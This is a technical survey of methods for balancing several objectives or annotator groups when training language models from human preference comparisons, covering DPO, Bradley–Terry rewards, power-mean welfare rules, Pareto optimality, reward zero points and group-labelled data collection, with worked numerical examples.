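# Balancing several objectives or groups when learning from human preferences without a fixed reward

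## Preference comparisons and the two meanings of "reward-free"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to give more responses of the preferred kind. They usually do this by turning the choices into one numerical score, the reward, and training the model to maximize it. This works well enough when the people choosing agree about what they want, but often they don't. One response may be more useful and the other safer, or one group of users may like what another dislikes, and a single score can hide both kinds of conflict. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train one model that balances several qualities or groups without fixing a single reward in advance.

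In this report, a policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. An objective is one quality on which people compare responses, such as helpfulness. A group is a set of annotators or users whose preferences developers treat together.

### Two pairs of responses

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B gives a full, well-organized answer. B is more helpful but also more harmful. The annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness independently, so the same pair could receive two opposite labels. An annotator who had to give one overall verdict would have to decide how much harm outweighs how much help, and nobody could recover that decision from the label.

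Asking about each objective separately is an older practice. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in some conversations and the more harmful one in others. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), Ji, Hong and colleagues released 166,800 comparisons, some with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and others in which annotators made the trade-off themselves.

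The second kind of conflict is between people. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a majority group that prefers response R1 to R2 and a minority group that prefers R2 to R1. Asking about each quality separately may not help here, because the two groups may disagree about the same quality.

### From choices to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

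To learn from choices, developers need a rule that links them to a score. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the probability of someone choosing y₁ over y₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference in their rewards. Equal rewards mean an even split, a difference of 1 means that 73 percent choose the better response, and a difference of 2 means that 88 percent do. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula from noisy judgment in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They assume that a person perceives each reward plus a random error and picks the response with the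 larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model.

Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model with a single number as its output, so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. Next they train the policy to earn a high reward, but on a leash. A learned reward is accurate only for responses similar to those that people compared, and a policy that pursues it without limit may also collapse into giving one high-scoring answer every time. So the training goal includes a KL penalty, a cost on the distance between the policy π and a reference policy π_ref, which is the model before preference training:

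maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the trained policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy more often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

### Leaving out the reward model

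*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers can skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The method, DPO, follows from a short derivation.

1. Solve the penalized problem for an arbitrary reward r. The best policy is π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is that, for each prompt, the training goal equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π_r.
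2. Turn the formula around to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). On its own this is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it.
3. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for both and drops out of the difference.
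4. What remains is a probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone. Fit the policy π_θ by minimizing −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))), averaged over the data, where y_w is the response that the annotator chose and y_l the one the annotator rejected.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order. The quantity β log(π_θ / π_ref) acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to one of this form. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

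In practice, DPO and RLHF can still produce different policies. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference policy never produces the third, and the data contain only comparisons in which the first beats the second. RLHF learns to give the first response every time, but the DPO loss is just as low for a policy that gives much of its probability to the third response, which never appears in the data. They also cite a test on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 preferred the output of a model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in 42 percent of cases and the output of a DPO model in 30 percent, and the rest were ties. DPO is simpler and takes less computation, but it depends heavily on comparisons that cover the responses the model might give.

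### What pooled comparisons hide

When β is small, the formula in step 1 can nearly eliminate the response a minority prefers. Suppose that 73 percent of annotators always choose R1 and 27 percent always choose R2, and that the reference policy gives each response half the time. A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the pooled choices scores R1 about 1 point higher than R2. With β = 1, the trained policy gives R1 73 percent of the time, which matches the annotators' choices. With β = 0.1, it gives R1 more than 99.99 percent of the time.

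Pooling two parties' preferences can also hide a compromise. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* with two equally large parties and three responses. The first party's rewards for A, B and C are 1, ½ and 0, and the second party's are 0, ½ and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 62 percent of the first party's choices favor A over B, but only 38 percent of the second party's do, so the pooled choices split evenly. The other pairs also split evenly, so a reward fitted to the pooled choices rates all three responses the same. A random tie-break may then select A or C, which gives one party nothing. If developers keep the party labels and fit two rewards, they can see that B gives each party ½. All three responses still average ½, however, so choosing B requires a rule that favors the worse-off party.

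### Two meanings of one label

Researchers often describe DPO and its relatives as "reward-free" because these methods avoid explicit reward modeling. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) and Ramesh and colleagues use the term in this sense, and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way. However, the derivation of DPO still starts from a Bradley–Terry reward, which it rewrites in terms of the policy. If people's choices do not come from such a reward, the derivation no longer applies, whether or not anyone trains a separate reward model.

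In the stronger sense, "reward-free" means that no reward need exist. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates how likely one response is to beat another, and then looks for an equilibrium of a game between two policies. Zhong and colleagues also use "reward-free" this way, for preferences that may have no score behind them. This approach is more general because people's preferences can run in a circle, a pattern that *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes the Bradley–Terry model cannot express. However, a group's average reward no longer means anything, so any method that balances groups by comparing their rewards needs another way to compare them.

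When a paper calls its method reward-free, then, the thing to check is what it assumes about people and not just which models it trains. (Reinforcement learning theory has a third, unrelated usage: in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent explores its surroundings without seeing rewards and receives a reward function afterwards.)

### Pareto optimality

Where rewards do exist, any balance between objectives should at least be Pareto optimal. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, so any gain on one objective requires a loss on another.

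Pareto optimality rules out little besides wasteful responses. In the example of Zhong and colleagues, responses A, B and C are worth (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) to the two parties, and none dominates another. A fourth response worth 0.4 to each party would not be Pareto optimal, because B is better for both. But Pareto optimality does not rank B above A, even though A gives the second party nothing. Preferring B requires a further judgment about fairness.

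The papers also apply Pareto optimality to different quantities. Zhong and colleagues compare the expected reward that each party receives. Because they learn those rewards from limited data, they use an approximate version, in which no other policy may leave every party at least as well off while raising some party's expected reward by a factor of 1 + τ or more. Chen and colleagues compare training losses, one for each objective. A policy with a low DPO loss fits people's comparisons well but may not produce responses that people value highly, so a result about one kind of Pareto optimality does not necessarily hold for the other.

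### When groups can stand in for objectives

If each group has a single reward, balancing groups is mathematically the same as balancing objectives. "Reward for group 1" replaces "reward for helpfulness", and any method for combining the rewards still works. Xiong and Singh therefore class earlier work on several parties, including that of Zhong and colleagues, as a special case of learning with several objectives. Conversely, Ramesh and colleagues point out that the "groups" in their method can be topics, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or mathematics, physics and chemistry.

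Xiong and Singh are more interested in the case where groups share the objectives but weigh them differently. In its simplest form, the reward of group n is a weighted sum, Σᵢ αᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ rᵢ(x, y), where rᵢ is the common reward for objective i and αᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the weight that group n gives it. Suppose two groups agree that one response scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and that another scores 0.4 and 0.8. A group that gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2 values the responses at 0.78 and 0.48, so it picks the first. A group with the opposite weights values them at 0.42 and 0.72, so it picks the second.

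This uses data efficiently, because everyone's comparisons can help estimate the same few rewards. It is also a strong assumption, because two groups may disagree about whether a joke is harmful at all, and no weighting of a common harmlessness score can represent that. Zhong and colleagues make a looser assumption. In their model, each party also weighs a small number of shared features, but the algorithm learns those features from the data, and they need not correspond to any named quality.

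Both versions face a problem that does not arise with a single reward. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so the zero point of each group's scale is arbitrary. In the example with A, B and C, adding 1 to all of the first party's rewards leaves every choice probability the same, but the values become (2, 0), (1½, ½) and (1, 1), and a rule that protects the worse-off party now picks C instead of B. Such shifts can change the result of rules that favor the worse-off, but not the result of a weighted sum with fixed weights. Xiong and Singh deal with this problem by fixing the average reward of a known baseline policy, while Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy.

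### One policy for everyone, or a policy that knows the group

A method may use group labels only during training, or it may also give them to the finished model. Zhong and colleagues' algorithm needs each training comparison labeled with the party that made it, but it produces one collective policy that answers a given prompt the same way whoever asks. Ramesh and colleagues attach the group's identity to the prompt, as an index or a short description, so the policy can answer the same question differently for different groups.

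With A, B and C, a policy that is given the user's group can choose A for the first party and C for the second, so both receive the full reward of 1. A collective policy can guarantee each party no more than ½. When the policy is given the group, most of the difficulty is in learning. Ramesh and colleagues trace unequal results to groups with little data and groups whose preferences are harder to learn. Better data or a larger model could narrow these gaps, but neither would let a collective policy give both parties their first choice. However, a policy that depends on the user's group can be used only when that group is known at the time of answering.

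## Deciding what a balanced policy is

Pareto optimality rules out wasteful policies but still leaves many to choose from. To pick one, developers need a rule that either combines the rewards on all objectives into a single number or specifies which combinations are acceptable. Two reasonable rules can select very different policies, even when everyone agrees on the rewards.

A small example with new numbers shows the differences. Suppose a user asks a question that is risky to answer in full, and the model can give three responses:

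- Response A answers in full. Its reward is 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness.
- Response B refuses. Its reward is 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness.
- Response C is a vague answer that is somewhat useful and somewhat risky. Its reward is 0.4 for each.

Responses A, B and C have rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), with helpfulness listed first. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time has expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both objectives. The same numbers could describe two groups, one that wants A and one that wants B.

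### Weighted sums, power means and target sets

Linear aggregation multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, A scores 0.7, C scores 0.4 and B scores 0.3, so the best policy gives A every time. With equal weights, A and B both score 0.5 and C scores 0.4, so every mixture of A and B is equally good, including giving A every time.

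A power mean is more flexible. For rewards z₁, z₂ and so on, with weights αᵢ that add up to 1, it is

M_p(z) = (Σ αᵢ zᵢᵖ)^(1/p), with p at most 1.

When p = 1, the power mean is the weighted sum. As p falls, low rewards count for more. As p approaches 0, the power mean becomes the geometric mean, z₁^α₁ · z₂^α₂, which economists call Nash welfare and which is zero whenever either reward is zero. As p goes to minus infinity, it becomes the smaller reward, regardless of the weights. Maximizing the smaller reward is often called the maximin rule.

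The table shows the best mixture of A and B for each value of p, with the weights kept at 0.7 and 0.3 and the rule applied to expected rewards. No rule in the table uses C, because an even split of A and B beats it on both objectives.

| Rule | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (weighted sum) | 100% | 0% |
| p = 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| p → 0 (geometric mean) | 70% | 30% |
| p = −1 | 60% | 40% |
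| p → −∞ (minimum) | 50% | 50% |

For p below 1, the power mean is highest when the ratio of A's probability to B's is (α₁/α₂)^(1/(1−p)). The same weights therefore produce different policies under different rules. For example, a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness gives it 70 percent of what is available under the geometric mean, but all of it under a weighted sum.

A developer can also specify a target set of acceptable expected rewards instead of a single number. Suppose the target is at least 0.45 on both objectives. Any mixture of A and B that gives A 45 to 55 percent of the time meets it. So does a policy that gives C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. If the target is at least 0.6 on both, no policy meets it, and the developer can settle for the closest policy, an even split between A and B.

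Xiong and Singh connect the two approaches by accepting every reward vector whose power mean, with exponent p, reaches a chosen level. With p = 1, the weighted sum of the rewards must reach that level. As p goes to minus infinity, the requirement becomes that every objective reach it. For any p up to 1, the target set is convex, so a mixture of two acceptable vectors is also acceptable. Their projection method, described in a later section, relies on this convexity.

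### The axioms behind power means

Power means may look like an arbitrary family, but a short list of conditions leads to them. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, considers rules that combine the well-being of several groups into one number. Five of the conditions are standard in welfare economics:

1. *Monotonicity.* If some group gains and no group loses, the number goes up.
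2. *Symmetry.* Swapping the groups' names, along with their weights, changes nothing.
3. *Continuity.* A tiny change in well-being cannot make the ranking of policies jump.
4. *Independence of unconcerned agents.* A group that is equally well off under two policies has no effect on which of them ranks higher.
5. *Independence of common scale.* Multiplying every group's well-being by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

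The Debreu-Gorman theorem implies that any rule that meets these conditions must rank policies by a weighted sum of powers or logarithms of the groups' well-being. Cousins adds two more conditions. Doubling every group's well-being must double the result, and the result must be 1 when every group's well-being is 1. Only power means satisfy all seven conditions.

A further condition, the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, limits p to at most 1. It requires that moving everyone closer to an unchanged average never makes the result worse. With equal weights, (0.5, 0.5) must therefore be at least as good as (1, 0). A power mean with p above 1 fails because it ranks (1, 0) higher. The weighted sum, where p is 1, passes only because it ranks the two equally.

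The strength of this result depends on how convincing its conditions are. The minimum fails strict monotonicity because it does not change if harmlessness stays at 0.5 and helpfulness rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It therefore belongs to the family only as a limit. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest reward, but it is not continuous. People may also reject the fourth condition. Someone who dislikes large gaps between groups may care how well off an unaffected group is, since that determines how far behind the others are.

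Cousins wrote the conditions for groups of people. Applying them to objectives also requires assuming that 0.4 of helpfulness is comparable to 0.4 of harmlessness.

The rules also change for losses, where lower is better, which matters for methods that compare each group's DPO loss. Cousins shows that the corresponding conditions then lead to power means with p of at least 1, which put more weight on the largest loss. Only the plain average and the worst case give the same answer for losses as for rewards. For anything in between, developers cannot treat a negative loss as a reward, because power means need inputs of zero or more. They also cannot subtract the loss from a large constant, because the DPO loss has no upper limit and some results would still be negative.

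### Average first or combine first

The table above combines the objectives' expected rewards. A developer could instead combine the rewards for each response and then average the results. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the first method "scalarised expected returns", u(E[r]), and the second "expected scalarised returns", E[u(r)], where r is the vector of rewards and u is the rule that combines them. Simpler names are expectation-first and response-first.

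For a weighted sum the order makes no difference. For the minimum it changes the answer completely:

- *Expectation-first.* An even split of A and B has expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), so its minimum is 0.5. No other policy does better.
- *Response-first.* The minimum for A is 0, because A has no harmlessness, and the minimum for B is also 0. The minimum for C is 0.4. The best policy gives C every time.

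Milder rules can also select C. With equal weights and positive p, the power mean of A's rewards is (½)^(1/p). When p is less than about 0.76, this mean falls below C's 0.4, so the response-first rule selects C.

Always giving C yields an expected reward of 0.4 on each objective, while picking among the three responses at random yields about 0.47. The policy chosen by the response-first minimum therefore has a lower average reward on both objectives, but it never produces an extreme response.

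Whether this is worth it depends on what the rewards measure. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades off a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients, so response-first suits this case. Expectation-first suits a policy whose benefits add up over many uses.

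The risky question looks more like the treatment plan. Under an even split, half the users who ask it get the full answer, and refusing the other half does not undo the harm. But if A and B are writing styles, each preferred by a different group, an even split gives each group its favorite half the time. That may be better than a style that neither group likes much.

In longer conversations, the rule can apply to the totals across all turns or to each turn separately. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a version that applies the rule at every step and then adds up the results. Suppose a conversation has two turns, with the same three responses available at each. Giving A and then B earns a total of (1, 1), while giving C twice earns (0.8, 0.8), so the minimum of the totals favors A followed by B. If the rule applies to each turn separately, A and B each score 0 and C scores 0.4,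 so giving C twice is better.

Papers on preference training differ in whether they combine objectives or groups before or after averaging. Xiong and Singh introduce the power mean as a way to combine the rewards of a single response, which is response-first, but their target sets and projection method use expected rewards. Cousins's theory is expectation-first because it averages well-being within each group before combining the groups. Ramesh and colleagues' worst-group method, discussed in a later section, also averages within each group, but it averages losses.

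Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) use response-first formulas in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*. They take the product or the minimum of the parties' rewards for the policy's response to each prompt, then average over prompts. Their main algorithm looks for a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same response to a given prompt. In the example it would choose C, because the product of the rewards is 0.16 for C and 0 for A and B.

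The difference affects what such a rule can guarantee. Zhong and colleagues note that, under convexity assumptions, the product rule gives each of M parties at least 1/M of the largest gain it could have had. If there are two parties and each could gain at most 1, each is guaranteed at least 0.5. The even split of A and B meets this guarantee. C gives each party only 0.4, which is possible because a choice among single responses does not satisfy the convexity assumption.

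### Can a weighted sum produce a balanced policy?

One reason Xiong and Singh give for using non-linear rules is that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one". This claim is too strong for expected rewards if the policy can be any mixture of responses, as the following three steps show.

1. Take two policies and average their probabilities for every response. The expected rewards of the new policy are the average of the original ones. The set of attainable reward vectors is therefore convex, with no dents. In the example it is a triangle with corners at A, B and C.
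2. Take any Pareto-optimal point in this set. Nothing attainable is better on every objective, so it must lie on the edge. Because the set is convex, one can draw a straight line through the point that leaves the whole set on one side. (With more than two objectives, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.)
3. The slope of the line gives a set of weights, none of them negative. With those weights, no attainable point has a higher weighted sum.

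*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, in reinforcement learning with several objectives, the right weights on the objectives can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random. The attainable expected rewards then form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides.

Steps 2 and 3 still work if developers add a KL penalty by subtracting β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) from each objective's expected reward. The KL divergence is a convex function of the policy, so averaging two policies gives a penalty no larger than the average of their penalties. On every objective, the averaged policy therefore scores at least as high as the average of the two policies' scores. The set of attainable values may no longer be convex, but it becomes convex if we also treat every vector worse than an attainable one as attainable, an assumption economists call free disposal. The added vectors are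 never Pareto optimal, so they don't affect either step.

In the example, equal weights do produce an even split between A and B. If the reference policy chooses each response a third of the time and β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes the equally weighted sum minus the penalty chooses A and B 42 percent of the time each and C the remaining 16 percent. Its expected rewards are about (0.484, 0.484). This policy also maximizes the lower of the two expected rewards minus the same penalty, so linear aggregation produces the most balanced policy here.

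### Where weighted sums fall short

In practice, nobody knows the right weights in advance. Equal weights work in the example because A and B mirror each other, which a developer could know only after learning the rewards. Plausible guesses can be far off. With the same reference policy and β = 0.1, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give expected rewards of about (0.830, 0.149). Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give about (0.955, 0.036), so a developer who meant to give harmlessness 30 percent of the influence would end up giving it almost none.

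A smaller penalty makes the result even more sensitive to the weights. With β = 0.01, moving the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5055, 0.4945) changes an even split between A and B to 75% A and 25% B. Without a penalty, any weight on helpfulness above one half makes the policy choose A every time.

With exactly equal weights and no penalty, all mixtures of A and B have the same weighted sum, so a training algorithm may stop at any of them. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) explains more generally that, even when the attainable set is convex, one set of weights can select a whole flat side of it, and a tiny change in the weights can make the solution jump from one end to the other. The paper proves that a smoothed form of Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, avoids this when the attainable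 set has flat sides. It selects a single reward vector for each set of weights, and that vector moves gradually as the weights change.

The KL penalty also breaks ties, as the 42–42–16 policy shows, but it favors policies close to the reference policy, and these need not be the fairest. If the reference policy gave A much more often than B, a policy trained with equal weights would too.

Linear aggregation can rule out a balanced policy when developers restrict which policies are allowed. If the model must give the same response every time, only A, B and C are available. None dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. But for any weights that add up to 1, either A or B scores at least 0.5, while C always scores 0.4, so no weights select C. More generally, *gTLO* (2022) notes that linear weights miss policies in the dents of a non-convex Pareto front. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective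 Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term "convex hull" for the policies that are best under some weighted sum. Here the convex hull contains only A and B, while the Pareto front also includes C.

Language models normally choose their words at random, so they are not restricted in this way unless developers make them always pick the most likely word. Even a deterministic policy can average (0.5, 0.5) over a thousand prompts like this one by answering half with A and half with B. The network's size can still be a limit, however. Averaging two policies' probabilities always gives a valid policy, but a single network of fixed size may be unable to reproduce it, so the attainable set for a real model may have dents that the theory doesn't account for.

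Chen and colleagues raise a different objection, about training rather than the choice of goal. The objectives' gradients can point in opposing directions, so a step that lowers the weighted loss may raise the loss on one objective. The convexity argument does not rule this out, because it applies to the set of possible policies and not to the path training takes through a network's parameters.

The claim of Xiong and Singh holds up best for response-first goals. A developer who wants every response to be balanced needs a non-linear rule. The response-first minimum selects C, but no weighted sum favors C because it is worse in expectation than an even split of A and B. The KL penalty does not change this. With β = 0.1, no choice of weights produces C more than 16 percent of the time, while the response-first minimum produces it 96 percent of the time.

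### Where is zero?

Non-linear rules for combining rewards depend on where each reward's zero point is, which preference comparisons don't determine. A weighted sum ranks policies the same way wherever the zero points are, because adding a constant to one objective's rewards changes every policy's score by the same amount.

Suppose the fitted harmlessness rewards are all 0.5 higher than before. The responses are now worth (1, 0.5), (0, 1.5) and (0.4, 0.9). The table shows what happens to the best policy without a KL penalty.

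| Rule, with equal weights | Original rewards | Harmlessness raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | any mixture of A and B | any mixture of A and B |
| Minimum, expectation-first | 50% A, 50% B | 75% A, 25% B |
| Geometric mean, expectation-first | 50% A, 50% B | 75% A, 25% B |
| Minimum, response-first | always C | always A |

For the expectation-first minimum, let a be the share of A. The expected rewards are a for helpfulness and 1.5 − a for harmlessness, and they are equal when a = 0.75. Harmlessness now appears well satisfied, so the rule favors helpfulness. The response-first minimum changes even more. A's lower reward is now 0.5, which is more than C's 0.4, so the rule goes from never giving the full answer to always giving it. People's choices have not changed in either case.

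Xiong and Singh fix the zero point by shifting the fitted rewards on each objective until a base policy's expected reward matches its known value. Suppose the base policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and its expected reward is known to be about 0.467 on both objectives. Under the raised harmlessness rewards, its expected harmlessness reward would be about 0.967. Subtracting 0.5 from those rewards corrects them, and the even split is best again.

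Under the Bradley–Terry model, the arbitrary constant in each objective's reward can differ between prompts. Expectation-first rules need only one number per objective, because only the constant's average affects an expected reward. A response-first rule would need a known value for every prompt, because the constant can change which response is best for that prompt.

This fix still requires someone to supply the base policy's value. If a developer decided that the base policy was worth 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, the best mixture under the minimum would again be 75 percent A. Comparisons cannot determine which value is right, so developers would need something else, such as people's absolute ratings of the base policy's responses. When the objectives stand for groups, choosing these values means judging how well off each group already is.

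Zhong and colleagues' method subtracts each party's lowest reward across all possible responses to the prompt. This removes the arbitrary constant without outside information, and it works separately for each prompt, as response-first rules require. However, the result can depend on responses that nobody would want. Suppose the model could also give a terrible response worth (0, −1). The lowest harmlessness reward is now −1, so subtracting it changes A's rewards to (1, 1) and C's to (0.4, 1.4). The product of the rewards is 1 for A and 0.56 for C, so the rule switches from C to A, even though the model never gives the terrible response.

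Subtracting the lowest reward also takes more data. For a weighted sum, Zhong and colleagues' guarantee requires comparisons that cover the kinds of responses the best policy gives. For the product and the minimum, the comparisons must also cover each party's worst responses, because the method has to estimate the lowest reward, which it treats as zero. Zhong and colleagues mention using a reference policy's reward as the zero point instead, which is close to Xiong and Singh's approach.

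Even when the zero point is right, rules that favor the worst-off can be hard to estimate. With equal weights, the geometric mean of 1 and 0 is 0, while that of 1 and 0.0001 is 0.01, so an error in one reward can become a hundred times larger in the result. Cousins cites this instability as a reason to use losses instead of rewards. For two groups with 1,000 independent examples each and losses between 0 and 1, Cousins's bound puts the error in a given model's combined loss below 0.047 with 95 percent probability. The bound is the same for every p of at least 1. It does not cover the ordinary DPO loss, because that loss has no upper limit.

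A power mean with p below 1 is generally undefined for negative rewards. Xiong and Singh clip negative rewards in their experiments, which keeps the formula usable but gives a bad response and a worse one the same reward.

A weakness of the weighted sum is that it depends on the scale of each reward. If all the harmlessness rewards double, B scores highest under equal weights and the even split is no longer among the best policies. The expectation-first minimum shifts to two-thirds A and one-third B, while the geometric mean stays at the even split. Zhong and colleagues note that, within the standard family of welfare rules, only the sum is unaffected by shifting a party's zero point, and only the product is unaffected by rescaling a party's rewards. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale by assuming that everyone chooses with the same amount of random error. If one group answers more consistently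 than another, its fitted rewards will lie further apart, and the weighted sum will treat its preferences as stronger.

In practice, the choice of rule may sometimes matter less than these examples suggest. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bakker and co-workers, who fine-tuned language models to find agreement among people with different views. Sum, product and minimum rules led to similar average ratings and to comparable results for the participants who disagreed most. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the particular data used, and they object that the experiment ignored zero points. One would also expect similar results if the parties' rewards roughly mirrored each other. In the three-response example, equal weights with a KL penalty select the same policy as the expectation-first minimum with the same penalty, but the two select different policies once the rewards become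 lopsided. With harmlessness raised by 0.5 and β = 0.1, the weights must be about 0.57 and 0.43 to match the minimum rule.

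## Collecting comparisons by objective and by group

The balancing rules in the previous section start from a separate reward for each objective or group. Developers have to learn those rewards from people's choices, so they usually record which objective each choice was about or who made it.

| Type of method | What the data must record |
|---|---|
| Balancing objectives, with known weights | The winner on each objective |
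| Balancing groups, as Ramesh and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues do | One overall winner and the annotator's group |
| Balancing groups that weigh shared objectives differently, as Xiong and Singh do | The winner on one objective, which objective it was, and the annotator's group |
| Inferring groups that nobody recorded | The winner and an ID that links each person's answers |

The ID in the last row can be anonymous, but recording it makes a large difference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rewards that are linear in a response's features. If developers can weight each person's choices separately, RLHF can reach any weighted average of the population's preferences. If the choices have no IDs, it can reach at most one such average, whatever mix of questions developers ask.

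### Learning weights instead of setting them

Most methods for several objectives treat the weights as known. Xiong and Singh propose learning them from which objective people bring up. For each pair of responses, a group names the objective on which the difference matters most to it, then says which response is better on that objective. The model assumes that the group names objective i with probability

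P(I = i) = exp(αᵢ · |rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂)|) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ · |rⱼ(x, y₁) − rⱼ(x, y₂)|).

The objective with the largest weighted gap is the most likely answer, but not a certain one. To estimate the weights, the algorithm first fits a reward for each objective. It then picks the weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the named objectives as probable as possible:

α̂ = argmax Σ log P(I | α, r̂, x, y₁, y₂), summed over the group's answers.

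The earlier pair of responses scored 0.9 and 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.3 and 0.8 on harmlessness, a gap of 0.5 on both objectives. A group with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has weighted gaps of 0.4 and 0.1, so it names helpfulness only 57 percent of the time. Because how often people name an objective doesn't equal its weight, the weight has to be estimated by inverting the formula. This takes a lot of data. With 1,000 answers about pairs like this one, the 95 percent margin of error on the weight of 0.8 is about 0.13 either way.

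The paper's formula adds the probabilities instead of their logarithms, probably by mistake, since the paper describes the method as maximum likelihood. As printed, the formula would put all the weight in this example on whichever objective the group named more often.

The model assumes that annotators judge the size of each gap, compare gaps across objectives on a common scale, and report the result honestly. It also assumes that everyone in a group shares the same weights and that those weights stay the same from prompt to prompt. Finally, it fixes the amount of randomness in people's answers. If a group answers more randomly than the formula assumes, its estimated weights will be too close to equal.

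Xiong and Singh's guarantee, covered in a later section, also requires an average reward gap of at least γ on every objective between responses from the best policy and the reference policy. If an objective never has a gap, people's answers give no information about its weight. The paper's experiments set the weights by hand, so they do not test whether people name objectives in this way.

### When nobody recorded the groups

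Suppose 1,000 people each compare responses A and B once. In one population, half the people always choose A and half always choose B. In another, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. Both give A about 500 votes. If the 1,000 people are a random sample from a large population, the vote counts follow the same distribution in both cases, so asking more people does not help tell the populations apart. Yet they call for different policies, because either response suits the indifferent population, while always giving A fails half of the split one.

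Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that people would rather not choose but the form requires a choice. They show which extra questions can distinguish the three cases.

| Population | Votes for A | Same person, asked twice, gives different answers | Chooses "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A, half always B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
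| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone would rather not choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

For mixtures of these cases, they measure lasting disagreement by τ, the variance between people in the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. It equals 1 for the split population and 0 for the other two. Two different people disagree more often than one person asked twice, and the difference in rates is τ/2. Developers can therefore estimate τ by repeating questions, and they can use a "no preference" option to find how many people would otherwise be forced to choose. They need both methods to tell all three cases apart.

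The bounds require large samples. For developers to tell with 95 percent confidence whether each quantity for a single question is above or below a threshold, when the true values are at least 0.1 away from it, the bounds require about 61,300 single answers, 15,300 pairs of repeated answers and 960 answers with the "no preference" option. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations succeeded with far fewer, using 512 single answers per question and at most 64 of each of the other kinds. The repeated answers must also be independent given the person's type. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make an indifferent population look split.

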